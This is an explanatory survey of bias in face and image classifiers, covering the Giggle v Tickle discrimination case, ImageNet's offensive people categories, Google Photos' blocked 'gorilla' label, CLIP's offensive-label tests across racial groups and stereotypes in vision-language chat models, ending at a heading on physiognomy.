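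According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), Giggle deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability because it preferred letting in some men by mistake to shutting out women. Staff could later review the accepted photographs and overrule the software. In September or early October 2021, Tickle found she could no longer post or comment. Somebody, probably Grover, had looked at her selfie during a general review and decided she was a man. Tickle sent eight emails about it, but Giggle never let her back in.

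The software admitted Tickle, and a person then removed her. Whether the software made a mistake depends on the definition of a woman. Its decision was a false positive under Giggle's policy, which excluded everyone of male sex at birth, but correct according to Tickle's own account and her birth certificate. Measuring the software's accuracy could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the correct label.

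In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), Justice Bromwich found that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by imposing a condition on all users that disadvantaged trans women. He awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars. He rejected her claim of direct discrimination, partly because she had not proved that Grover, who thought she looked like a man, knew she was trans.

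Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia found that Giggle and Grover had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, by removing her and by refusing to readmit her, and doubled the damages. Under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, gender identity includes a person's gender-related appearance, so Tickle did not have to prove that Grover knew she was trans. The judges also held that Giggle could not defend itself against a claim of gender identity discrimination by arguing that its app was a lawful measure to promote equality between women and men. In September 2026 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal, according to Human Events' *Giggle for Girls denied appeal with Australian High Court* (2026).

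Both findings concern decisions that people made, but the reasoning could also matter for software, because a classifier that rejects a trans woman's selfie likewise acts on her appearance without knowing who she is. A company that left the rejection to the software might find it hard to plead ignorance. However, the judges stressed that nobody in this case had relied on the Act's general exemptions, which include one for services that only one sex can use.

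### Classifiers as a colonial project

*Auto-essentialization* (2021), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Madeleine Pape and Alex Hanna, also includes women-only platforms among its examples. They argue that gender classifiers extend a colonial project of sorting bodies by sex and race. In their account, colonial rulers forced a European division into two genders on peoples with other gender systems. Sexologists then gave this division a scientific form, while physiognomists, who claimed to read character from the face, ranked women and non-Europeans as inferior. They argue that today's developers use software to restore the same supposedly natural differences, with the white face as the model for distinguishing men from women.

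Laws and books from the colonial period show that officials policed gender and that some scientists tied sexual difference to racial rank. In British India, the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 set up a register of suspected "eunuchs", a word officials applied to hijras, who had long had their own social role. Police could arrest registered people for wearing women's clothes in public. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing wrote that men and women differed more sharply in more highly developed races.

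The link between colonial gender categories and modern software is an interpretation. Classifiers have two labels, as colonial registers did, but an engineer could have taken those labels from passports or customers' requests without any thought of race. Gender Shades found that classifiers mistook darker-skinned women for men more often than they misclassified any other group. This fits the idea that the classifiers use a white model of womanhood, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women. Showing a direct historical link would require tracing how particular labels, datasets or methods passed from one period to the next.

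The argument is stronger as a claim about power. A colonial official and a company with a gender classifier can each decide what someone is by looking at them, without asking, and act on that decision. This is true even if the engineer who built the classifier has never heard of sexology. But it is also true of Giggle's manual review, so the software can't be the whole problem.

### Statistics, discounts and measuring bias

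Defenders of gender classifiers can point to uses in which no individual's label matters much. Ferreira and Valença (2026) report in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* that Amazon's documentation describes its gender labels as useful for statistics, not as a way to determine anyone's gender identity.

A classifier can mislabel individuals and still give a good estimate of the overall share of women and men. Suppose that half of a shop's visitors are women and half are men, and that its software labels 99.4% of the women and 95.4% of the men correctly, as Amazon's classifier did on the Instagram photographs. It will label 99.4% of the women and 4.6% of the men as female, so the shop will count 52% of its visitors as women. An analyst who knows both rates can correct this by subtracting 4.6 from 52 and dividing the result by 94.8 (the difference between 99.4 and 4.6), which gives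 50%. There are usually too few trans visitors for errors about them to change the total much. The shop can therefore get a good estimate without learning anything about its trans visitors, and the software will label every non-binary visitor as either female or male.

Researchers can also use gender labels to measure bias. To find out whether a large photo archive shows fewer women than men as scientists, they need a label for each picture, and they often can't ask the people in it. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that gender data can help reduce gender bias, but ask which biases remain invisible. Researchers who label people only as male or female can find that women are missing from the archive, but not that non-binary people are.

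Keyes recommends asking people their gender where possible. An advertiser may not need to know it. Software that detects make-up would find more of a cosmetics company's likely customers than a gender classifier would, because it would include men who wear make-up.

The statistical defence fails when a label decides how one person is treated. In 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used a gender classifier to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. The discount was well meant, but a trans woman misclassified as a man would have had to pay full fare, even if the machine's total count of women that day was accurate.

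### Google and Microsoft drop their labels

In February 2020 Google removed gender labels from its image service, which now labels people "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google said it made the change because nobody can reliably infer gender from appearance.

Microsoft followed in June 2022 with a wider withdrawal that covered gender, age, emotion, hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until June 2023. The company said that scientists do not agree on what emotions are and that emotions are difficult to infer from facial expressions across regions and groups. It also warned that customers could use labels for gender and similar traits to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft ended general access to the technology but kept it for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

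Ferreira and Valença searched public documents from Amazon, Face++ and Google for evidence of 19 recommended practices, such as assessing whether a product needs to identify gender. Amazon and Face++ fell short on that practice and on including non-binary people, and both inferred one of two genders from physical features. Amazon did so even though its database of celebrities includes non-binary people.

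The two researchers did not test the products on photographs, and they counted a practice as missing if they found no document about it. Their audit therefore measures how open the companies are more than how well their products perform. Valença had also helped write the list of practices. Google did best, partly because it no longer sells a gender classifier, although the audit's selection rules required products to have one.

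## ImageNet's categories for people

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, in 2009. It had 2,832 categories for people. Some were jobs or hobbies, such as "trumpeter" and "gymnast". Others were slurs, moral judgements ("bad person") or facts that a photograph can't show ("debtor"). When the ImageNet team reviewed the categories a decade later, it found only 158 suitable for training software to recognise people.

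### Nouns, search engines and paid workers

ImageNet's makers wanted photographs of as many kinds of things as possible, and they took their list of kinds from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. WordNet puts words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "auto", into one entry and arranges the entries in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table and a trumpeter is a kind of person.

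The team then searched for each entry on several image search engines, in several languages. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that only about one result in ten matched the entry. So the team paid more than 50,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to check 160 million pictures. Each worker saw a category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on those that fitted. The team added a picture to the collection if enough workers agreed that it fitted.

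This method works for categories such as Burmese cats, but it caused problems at every step when applied to people. WordNet is a database of English words, so it includes insults. The team removed entries whose definitions contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many offensive entries had no such warning. The search engines favoured the most distinctive pictures for each word, so the results for "Bahamian" were mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. The team required more agreement for difficult categories, but there were so many candidates that some mismatched pictures still passed.

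The people who labelled ImageNet's photographs did not have to know anything about the people in them. *Excavating AI* (2019), by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, describes a photograph of a woman asleep on a plane, with one arm around her pregnant stomach, in the category "snob". ImageNet labelled a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser" and a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac". Crawford and Paglen compare such labels to physiognomy. A face does not show whether someone steals, so more photographs would not have made "kleptomaniac" a better category.

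### ImageNet Roulette

These labels had received little public attention until September 2019, when Crawford, a researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute, and Paglen, an artist, released a web app called ImageNet Roulette alongside an exhibition in Milan. Users uploaded a photograph, and the app passed any face it detected to a neural network trained only on ImageNet's pictures of people. It then returned the photograph with a box around the face and a label. The network had 2,395 categories, according to Gregory Barber's *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (2019).

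Some labels were sensible. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reported that the app suggested "politician" for John F. Kennedy. The app labeled Barber, a reporter for WIRED, a "psycholinguist" in one picture and a nobody in another. Fortune (2019) reported that people with darker skin had shared results such as "convict" and "wrongdoer, offender". Barber also saw the app label people with outdated racial terms.

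These examples cannot show how often the app insulted each group, because users were more likely to share startling results and nobody counted the rest. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* called the output "mostly gibberish", but Crawford had already said the project was meant to show how badly software interprets pictures of people. The app had to choose from the labels in its training data, which included "convict", so it was bound to give some strangers that label.

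### The argument of "Excavating AI"

Crawford and Paglen argue that training a classifier on a category such as "loser" assumes that losers are a fixed kind of person and share something a camera can record. More broadly, they argue that classifying people is always political, because somebody decides which categories exist and who belongs in each.

One of Crawford and Paglen's examples is UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 faces that labels everyone White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". They compare it to racial classification in apartheid South Africa, where the government sorted people into four races, partly by appearance, and reclassified some of them several times. They believe no neutral set of categories exists, so deleting offensive words would not satisfy them.

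In both apartheid's system and a research dataset, someone assigns people a race by looking at them, but only apartheid's categories determined where they could live. The broader claim that every category is political is hard to apply, because a dataset's owners still need some way to decide which categories to delete. Someone also chose the category "scuba diver", but few divers would object to it. Yang and colleagues suggest that software might reasonably identify swimmers to keep them safe, and conclude that the ethics of classifying people depends on how the classification is used.

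### The team's own review

The ImageNet team had begun its review in autumn 2018, a year before the app appeared, so the app did not prompt it. In January 2019 the team disabled downloads of everything except a popular version with 1,000 categories, without publicly explaining why. One graduate student who had asked for the data assumed the website had technical problems. The team published its findings on 17 September 2019, while people were sharing their ImageNet Roulette results, and the app may have affected the timing of the announcement.

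Twelve graduate students first read the definitions of all 2,832 categories and marked the unsafe ones. These included slurs and profanity, but also labels that could offend if applied wrongly, such as those for religion, nationality or sexual orientation. The students marked both "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as unsafe. They were told to mark a category unsafe if in doubt.

Online workers then rated how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team called a category "imageable" if its average score was at least 4. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20.

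| Result of the review | Categories | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not imageable | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and imageable | 158 | 133,697 |
| All people categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second test, which is that a word can be easy to picture even if nobody can tell from a photograph whether it applies to someone. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although daughters look like any other girls or women.

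The team also trained a network to distinguish 143 of the safe categories. It correctly classified 63.8% of the pictures in imageable categories and 53.0% of those in the others. But it scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Workers had approved pictures of ancient artefacts that the search engines returned for this word, some with no people in them. The network could do well by recognising old objects, so high accuracy on a category does not prove that the category describes anything visible about people.

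In the last part of the review, workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 surviving categories. On average, 6.2% of the skin colour labels were "dark", compared with 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player".

The team proposed a web tool that would balance a category by leaving out pictures of the larger group. If a hypothetical "programmer" category contained 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, the tool would keep 18 of each. It would drop two pictures of women so that nobody could infer that every missing picture had the label "male". The tool could balance only one trait at a time, because balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few pictures. A category with equal numbers of women and men might therefore still contain hardly any darker-skinned women.

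The team decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because being labelled with the wrong gender or skin colour could distress the person shown, so other researchers cannot use them to measure a program's errors for each group.

In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 people categories from the full collection. That left 130, 28 fewer than the review had found suitable.

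### The 1,000-category version

When researchers mention ImageNet, they usually mean the version with 1,000 categories, which was used in an annual competition until 2017. A University of Toronto team won in 2012 with a neural network, which helped start the current boom in artificial intelligence. This version has three "person" categories (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), although Crawford and Paglen wrote that it left such categories out. The 2021 update did not change any of the 1,000 categories.

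ImageNet's pictures of other things also contain people. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, used software to search the 1,000-category version for faces and found at least 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. They also identified 62 pictures, in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts or appeared to have been taken without consent, including photographs taken up women's skirts. Using face search websites, they could easily find the real names of people in such pictures, most of them women.

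These women's complaint is that someone took or used their photographs without their consent. Better labels would not help them, because "miniskirt" may already be an accurate description of the picture. The ImageNet team has since made a version with blurred faces and found that programs trained on it recognise objects almost as well. ImageNet still offers the 1,000-category competition data for download.

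### 80 Million Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane also examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University introduced in 2006. Its makers entered more than 53,000 WordNet nouns into image searches, according to Biometric Update. Each picture measured 32 by 32 pixels.

VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Researchers had cited the collection more than 1,700 times, but Prabhu and Birhane believed their critique of it was the first.

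They recommended deleting the offensive categories. The makers instead apologised and withdrew the whole collection in the summer of 2020. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the pictures were so small that people could hardly recognise what they showed, so even checking them by hand would not guarantee removing every offensive one.

ML-Images, an image collection from the Chinese company Tencent, also used WordNet's vocabulary. Prabhu and Birhane found that it contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had judged unsafe. These included "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

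### How much the labels were used

ImageNet's makers told WIRED that researchers rarely used the pictures in the people categories, and Crawford agreed. ImageNet Roulette is therefore not evidence that any commercial product labeled people as convicts. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told WIRED that ImageNet's other categories were a more likely source of bias in widely used programs. About 15% of the pictures in those categories contain people, so a program trained on them might learn to associate black people with basketball, for example.

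This objection is a reason to think the labels did less damage, but it does not excuse them. Anyone could download them for ten years, and Tencent's collection shows that similar labels reached other datasets. Newer models trained on web captions do not need WordNet's list, but they can learn insults from the web.

### Michael Lyons and the JAFFE photographs

"Excavating AI" begins its account of training data with JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it was based on the assumption of a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings.

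Michael Lyons, one of JAFFE's creators, rejects both claims. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) explains that he and his colleagues took the photographs in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people perceive expressions. They described the expressions as posed and never claimed that the photographs revealed feelings. Sixty Japanese women rated how strongly each picture expressed six emotions. Lyons (2021) reports in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that "fear" received the highest rating in only 25% of the pictures in which a volunteer had posed fear. JAFFE's documentation also included a warning that expressions are always mixtures of emotions.

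Other researchers later used JAFFE to train and test expression classifiers, so often that Lyons publicly questioned the practice in 2007. Crawford and Paglen were right that it was widely used this way but wrong about why JAFFE was made.

Lyons also objects that the two exhibited the women's faces in Milan and Paris without asking them. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use. The foundation that hosted the Milan exhibition argued that the show qualified, though visitors had to buy tickets. A photograph showing one of the women later appeared for sale on Getty Images, and she was shocked when Lyons told her. Exhibiting the faces without asking was an embarrassing lapse for critics who had condemned others for using photographs without people's knowledge.

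A journal republished the essay in 2021 and then corrected it. According to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the editor removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns" and deleted the sentence about JAFFE's purpose.

Lyons's criticism undermines the essay's first example, but not its account of the people categories, since the ImageNet team's own review confirmed that most of them were unsuitable. He also agrees with Crawford and Paglen on a larger point, arguing that better categories cannot make surveillance fair because it gives the watcher power over the watched. They similarly criticize IBM's collection of Flickr photographs, arguing that a greater variety of faces simply makes surveillance more efficient.

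### Copies of deleted datasets

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images asked people to delete their copies but could not force them to. CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark, still consists of pictures from the collection, though with new labels. Paglen told WIRED that copies of the full ImageNet were probably still on servers and home computers.

Other withdrawn datasets have continued to circulate. In 2019, Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of faces, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance footage of students. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that both remained available through file-sharing websites and as part of other datasets, and that researchers kept using them in published papers. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls such collections "zombie datasets".

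One reason is that researchers may not know that a dataset has been withdrawn, or why. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard procedure for withdrawing one, and creators often give no explanation. 80 Million Tiny Images was an exception, because its makers explained their decision and a popular website for researchers added a warning not to use it.

Withdrawal can still reduce use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022 on GitHub, a website for sharing code, while an earlier study had found 21. Neither count covers companies that keep their code private. Crawford and Paglen warn that deletion also makes those companies harder to investigate, because outsiders can no longer examine the pictures and labels a program learned from.

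## Offensive labels from Google Photos to CLIP

In June 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures automatically, put photographs of two black people in a folder labelled "gorillas". "Gorilla" is a sensible category for a photo app, unlike ImageNet's "kleptomaniac", and the fault lay in applying it to people. Google blocked the label, and eight years later the app still could not find a picture of a gorilla. Newer image models let users type in any label. When OpenAI tested its model CLIP in 2021, it put 14.4% of black people's faces in an animal category.

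### The missing gorillas

Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found the "gorillas" folder in Google Photos after a friend sent him a link to some snapshots. The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021) reports 80 mistagged photographs. Alciné complained on Twitter, and a Google engineer replied within 90 minutes. Google then removed the "gorilla" label and the ability to search for gorillas, a step that Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) described as temporary.

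According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google blamed its training data, which included too few photographs of black people. Google promised longer-term work on recognizing dark-skinned faces better and on words that need care when labeling photographs of people.

Journalists checked the app twice in the following years. WIRED tested it in 2018, and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, has preserved the report. Google confirmed that it was still blocking "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men.

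The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes the second test. Apple's search found cats and kangaroos, but its only result for "gorilla" was a picture of Gorilla Tape, a brand of sticky tape with the word on its packaging, according to prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can’t Find Monkeys*. Amazon's app returned almost every kind of primate. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, so its failure to find gorillas is not evidence that Microsoft blocked the label.

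A block hides a label after the network has scored the photograph. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a woman a score of 0.6 for "gorilla" and 0.3 for "person". With "gorilla" blocked, the app shows "person", but the network still produces the same two scores, which only retraining could change. Users see the same result whether or not Google has retrained the network, so the journalists' tests prove that the block remained in place but do not prove that the network still confused people with gorillas.

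Google had a good reason to keep the block even if its network had improved. An error rate of one in a million would still produce 1,000 offensive labels in a billion photographs of black people, and few users need to search for gorillas. But a company can block only the words it has thought of. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who worked on the second audit of gender classifiers, told AlgorithmWatch that development teams were overwhelmingly white and male, which made them unlikely to notice such failures, and that companies were only beginning to test for them formally (*Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*).

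### How CLIP matches pictures with phrases

Google could remove "gorilla" because its app chose from a list of labels that Google controlled. CLIP has no such list. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Nobody sorted these pictures into categories by hand, as workers had for ImageNet.

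CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's list becomes more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to the lists of other captions.

To classify a picture, a user writes some phrases, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP measures how similar the picture is to each phrase and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 100%. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities, the share for the first phrase is:

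exp(100 × s₁) ÷ [exp(100 × s₁) + exp(100 × s₂) + …]

Suppose a man's face has a similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a criminal" and 0.22 to "a photo of a human being", and the user has supplied no other phrases. The formula gives "criminal" 88% and "human being" 12%, so a tiny difference in similarity looks like a confident answer. If the user deletes "criminal" from the list, "human being" gets 100%, because the shares must add up to 100% however badly the phrases fit.

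Whoever writes the phrases therefore shapes the result. Radford and colleagues warn that any developer can invent a category and CLIP will return some answer. They give the example of a developer who asks CLIP to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store.

### OpenAI's test on FairFace

FairFace is a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces, which its makers balanced by age, gender and seven racial categories. OpenAI ran CLIP on 10,000 of them. The list of labels had one for each combination of race and gender, 14 in all, plus four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows how often CLIP chose one of the seven offensive labels:

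| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP repeated the pattern from Google Photos, giving non-human labels to black people almost twice as often as to the next most affected group. It applied crime-related labels most often to white people, contrary to the usual stereotype. By gender, 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women received crime-related labels.

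The other labels on the list may explain the high rate for white people. When OpenAI tested CLIP on identifying race, the model was correct for only 58.3% of white people, compared with 91.3% of everyone else. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites earlier research which found that CLIP tends to match white faces with the plain word "person" and to mark race only for others. If a label such as "white man" is a poor match for white men, CLIP can choose "criminal" even if that label isn't a good match either.

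The list of labels greatly affected the results for children. CLIP gave an offensive label to 35.0% of children aged three to nine and 29.5% of those aged ten to 19. When OpenAI added the label "child" and tested the same model again, the rates fell to 4.3% and 14.7%. For people in their twenties, the rate changed little, from 16.3% to 15.0%.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, a separate OpenAI paper on the same tests, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) conclude that the choice of categories is a key factor in how bias appears. They also tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, this time counting every label whose score passed a minimum. With a list of 300 occupations and a minimum of 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the minimum to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer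 could hide these associations by raising the minimum, but CLIP would still have learned them.

### From 400 million to 2 billion captions

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so outside researchers mostly study similar models whose data is public. Many of these models were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million links to web pictures with their captions, or on its successor, LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion. Developers generally expect models to improve with more data.

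Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested whether it also makes a model less racist. They examined 14 models, which included three designs available in versions for both datasets. Their test photographs came from the Chicago Face Dataset, a set of studio portraits of 597 people who had all worn the same grey T-shirt and had chosen their own race and gender from a short list. The models had to choose from OpenAI's seven offensive labels and one acceptable label, "human being". The table shows how often two of the designs chose "criminal", one with about 150 million adjustable numbers and one with about 428 million:

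| Group | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion pairs | Larger model, 400 million pairs | Larger model, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| Black women | 44% | 33% | 21% | 41% |
| Latina women | 21% | 14% | 4% | 39% |
| White women | 13% | 21% | 2% | 23% |
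| Asian women | 7% | 2% | 0% | 7% |

When trained on more data, the larger model labelled people in every group "criminal" more often, and black and Latino men most often. The same change made the smaller model use the label less often for every group except white women, and made the third design, which is also small, use it less often for everyone. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), which Birhane advised, announced that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but in this study that was true only of the larger model.

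For black men, the larger model's use of "suspicious person" fell by 65 percentage points, about as much as its use of "criminal" rose. Its use of "human being" for them rose by only about one point, so the extra data had mostly replaced one accusation with a graver one. White women had the largest overall increase in offensive labels, since "human being" fell by 56 points for them.

Birhane and colleagues also report that animal labels became less common as the data grew, while "criminal" became more common. Animal labels fell by at most 1.8 percentage points for any group, because the models almost never chose them with either dataset. *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to filter web data for such models, repeated OpenAI's test and found that its best models gave a non-human label to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group. Google Photos' mistake had become rare in these tests, even without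 a block on the word.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier study that Birhane also worked on, found that the average score for "criminal" on black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65 with the larger dataset. It used the same portraits and datasets, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Crime words in the captions

Models like CLIP can learn a link between race and crime from captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for such links in almost all of that dataset. They used software to find about 200 million people in the pictures and to label each person's apparent gender and race. Then they searched the captions for 63 words related to crime.

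Men appeared in pictures with these captions 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. People who looked black appeared 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, while people who looked white appeared 22% less often. The racial labels are uncertain, since two human checkers agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

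Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether such patterns carry over into models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with how strongly CLIP-type models linked that category with women. A linear fit accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. They found a similar result for Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked the categories with non-white people. Crime captions could therefore plausibly cause models to label black men "criminal", but this study does not demonstrate it.

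Training on more data can also give a model subtler prejudices. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that CLIP models trained on larger datasets had biased impressions of faces that were structured more like people's.

Data quality matters as well as quantity. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models on tasks with misleading clues. One task was to recognise a country car, such as a pickup truck, in front of a city street. The researchers scored each model on the combination of car and surroundings that it handled worst. Larger models did no better on this task. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered one of similar size. Because the task involved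 cars rather than offensive labels, this is only indirect evidence that filtering captions would make "criminal" less common.

### What a forced choice can prove

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, phrasing or models could easily reverse their results. They defend their choices as standard because they took the offensive labels from OpenAI and the method from published example code. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of picking labels to get a striking result, but the 77% figure still doesn't estimate how often a real product would call a black man a criminal.

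"Human being" was the only label on their list that wasn't an insult. People rarely caption photographs "human being"; they are more likely to write "man", "teacher" or "my sister", so the phrase may be a weak match for any face. Whenever another label scores higher, the model returns an insult. OpenAI's experiment with "child" suggests that adding a few ordinary words could have lowered the rates a great deal.

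The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because everyone in the portraits wore the same shirt and a neutral expression, and every model had the same list of labels for every face. Clothing and background therefore cannot explain why the models labelled black men "criminal" more often than Asian men. But the ranking of the groups can change with the test. White people had the highest rate of crime-related labels in OpenAI's test, while in this one the models labelled white men "criminal" less often than black and Latino men.

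A portrait cannot show that someone is a "criminal", just as it cannot show that someone is a "kleptomaniac", one of ImageNet's labels. "Criminal" would be unjustified even if a model applied it at equal rates to every race, so a careful developer would leave it off the list of labels.

A carefully chosen list of labels, with options such as "child" and "teacher", cannot prevent every problem, because people also use CLIP-type models to search for pictures without such a list. When someone types "criminal" into a photo archive, the software ranks the pictures by how well they match that word. If the model associates black men with crime, pictures of them may come first.

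### Models that can refuse

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also interpret pictures, but they answer in their own words and can decline a question. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tested five such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. They took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, one for each combination of five races and two genders, keeping the clothes, pose and background the same.

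The researchers showed the models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, which appeared better educated and which would be more comfortable to approach. They asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. In the rest, the models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. They often judged Black women to earn less, whoever the other person was, and white men to earn more.

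This is another forced choice, because the instructions allowed only "A" or "B". But the design is better than a list of insults, because the two pictures differ in little except race and gender. Some of the answers may match real differences in average pay, but they are still stereotypes when a model applies them to two people with the same job, clothes and office.

General-purpose models can also compare faces, but less accurately for some groups than for others. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini correctly judged 80.1% of pairs of photographs of Asian women, compared with an average of 90.0% for all groups. Qwen, a Chinese model, was also least accurate for Asian women, at 58.0%.

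Refusals can hide a stereotype, much as Google's block hid a label. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to edit artificial faces to look, for example, "Hispanic and gay". Google's model refused at most 0.1% of these requests, and OpenAI's refused 17% to 30%, depending on the collection of faces. The researchers then asked the companies' models whether the person in a picture was gay or straight, and both consistently refused to say.

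Datta and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to tell the edited "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% when both sets came from the same kind of request. The image models had evidently learned to associate gay people with a consistent appearance, and the refusals did not remove that association.

Image generators also have to fill in people's appearance when a user does not specify it. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. In early 2026 Balestrio tested newer image models from Google and OpenAI with four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and collected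 3,200 pictures. More than 96% of each model's pictures showed people who looked white. Google's model produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men, with lighter skin.

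## Predicting sexuality, criminality and personality from faces

Scientists had rejected physiognomy, the reading of character from faces, by the middle of the 20th century, but since 2016 several research teams have trained neural networks to do something very similar. One network distinguished ID photographs of criminals from those of other men with about 90% accuracy, and another could usually pick out the gay person from a pair of dating profiles. Critics replied that the networks could have relied on smiles, make-up, glasses or the source of the pictures rather than on anatomy.

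### Lombroso, Galton and race

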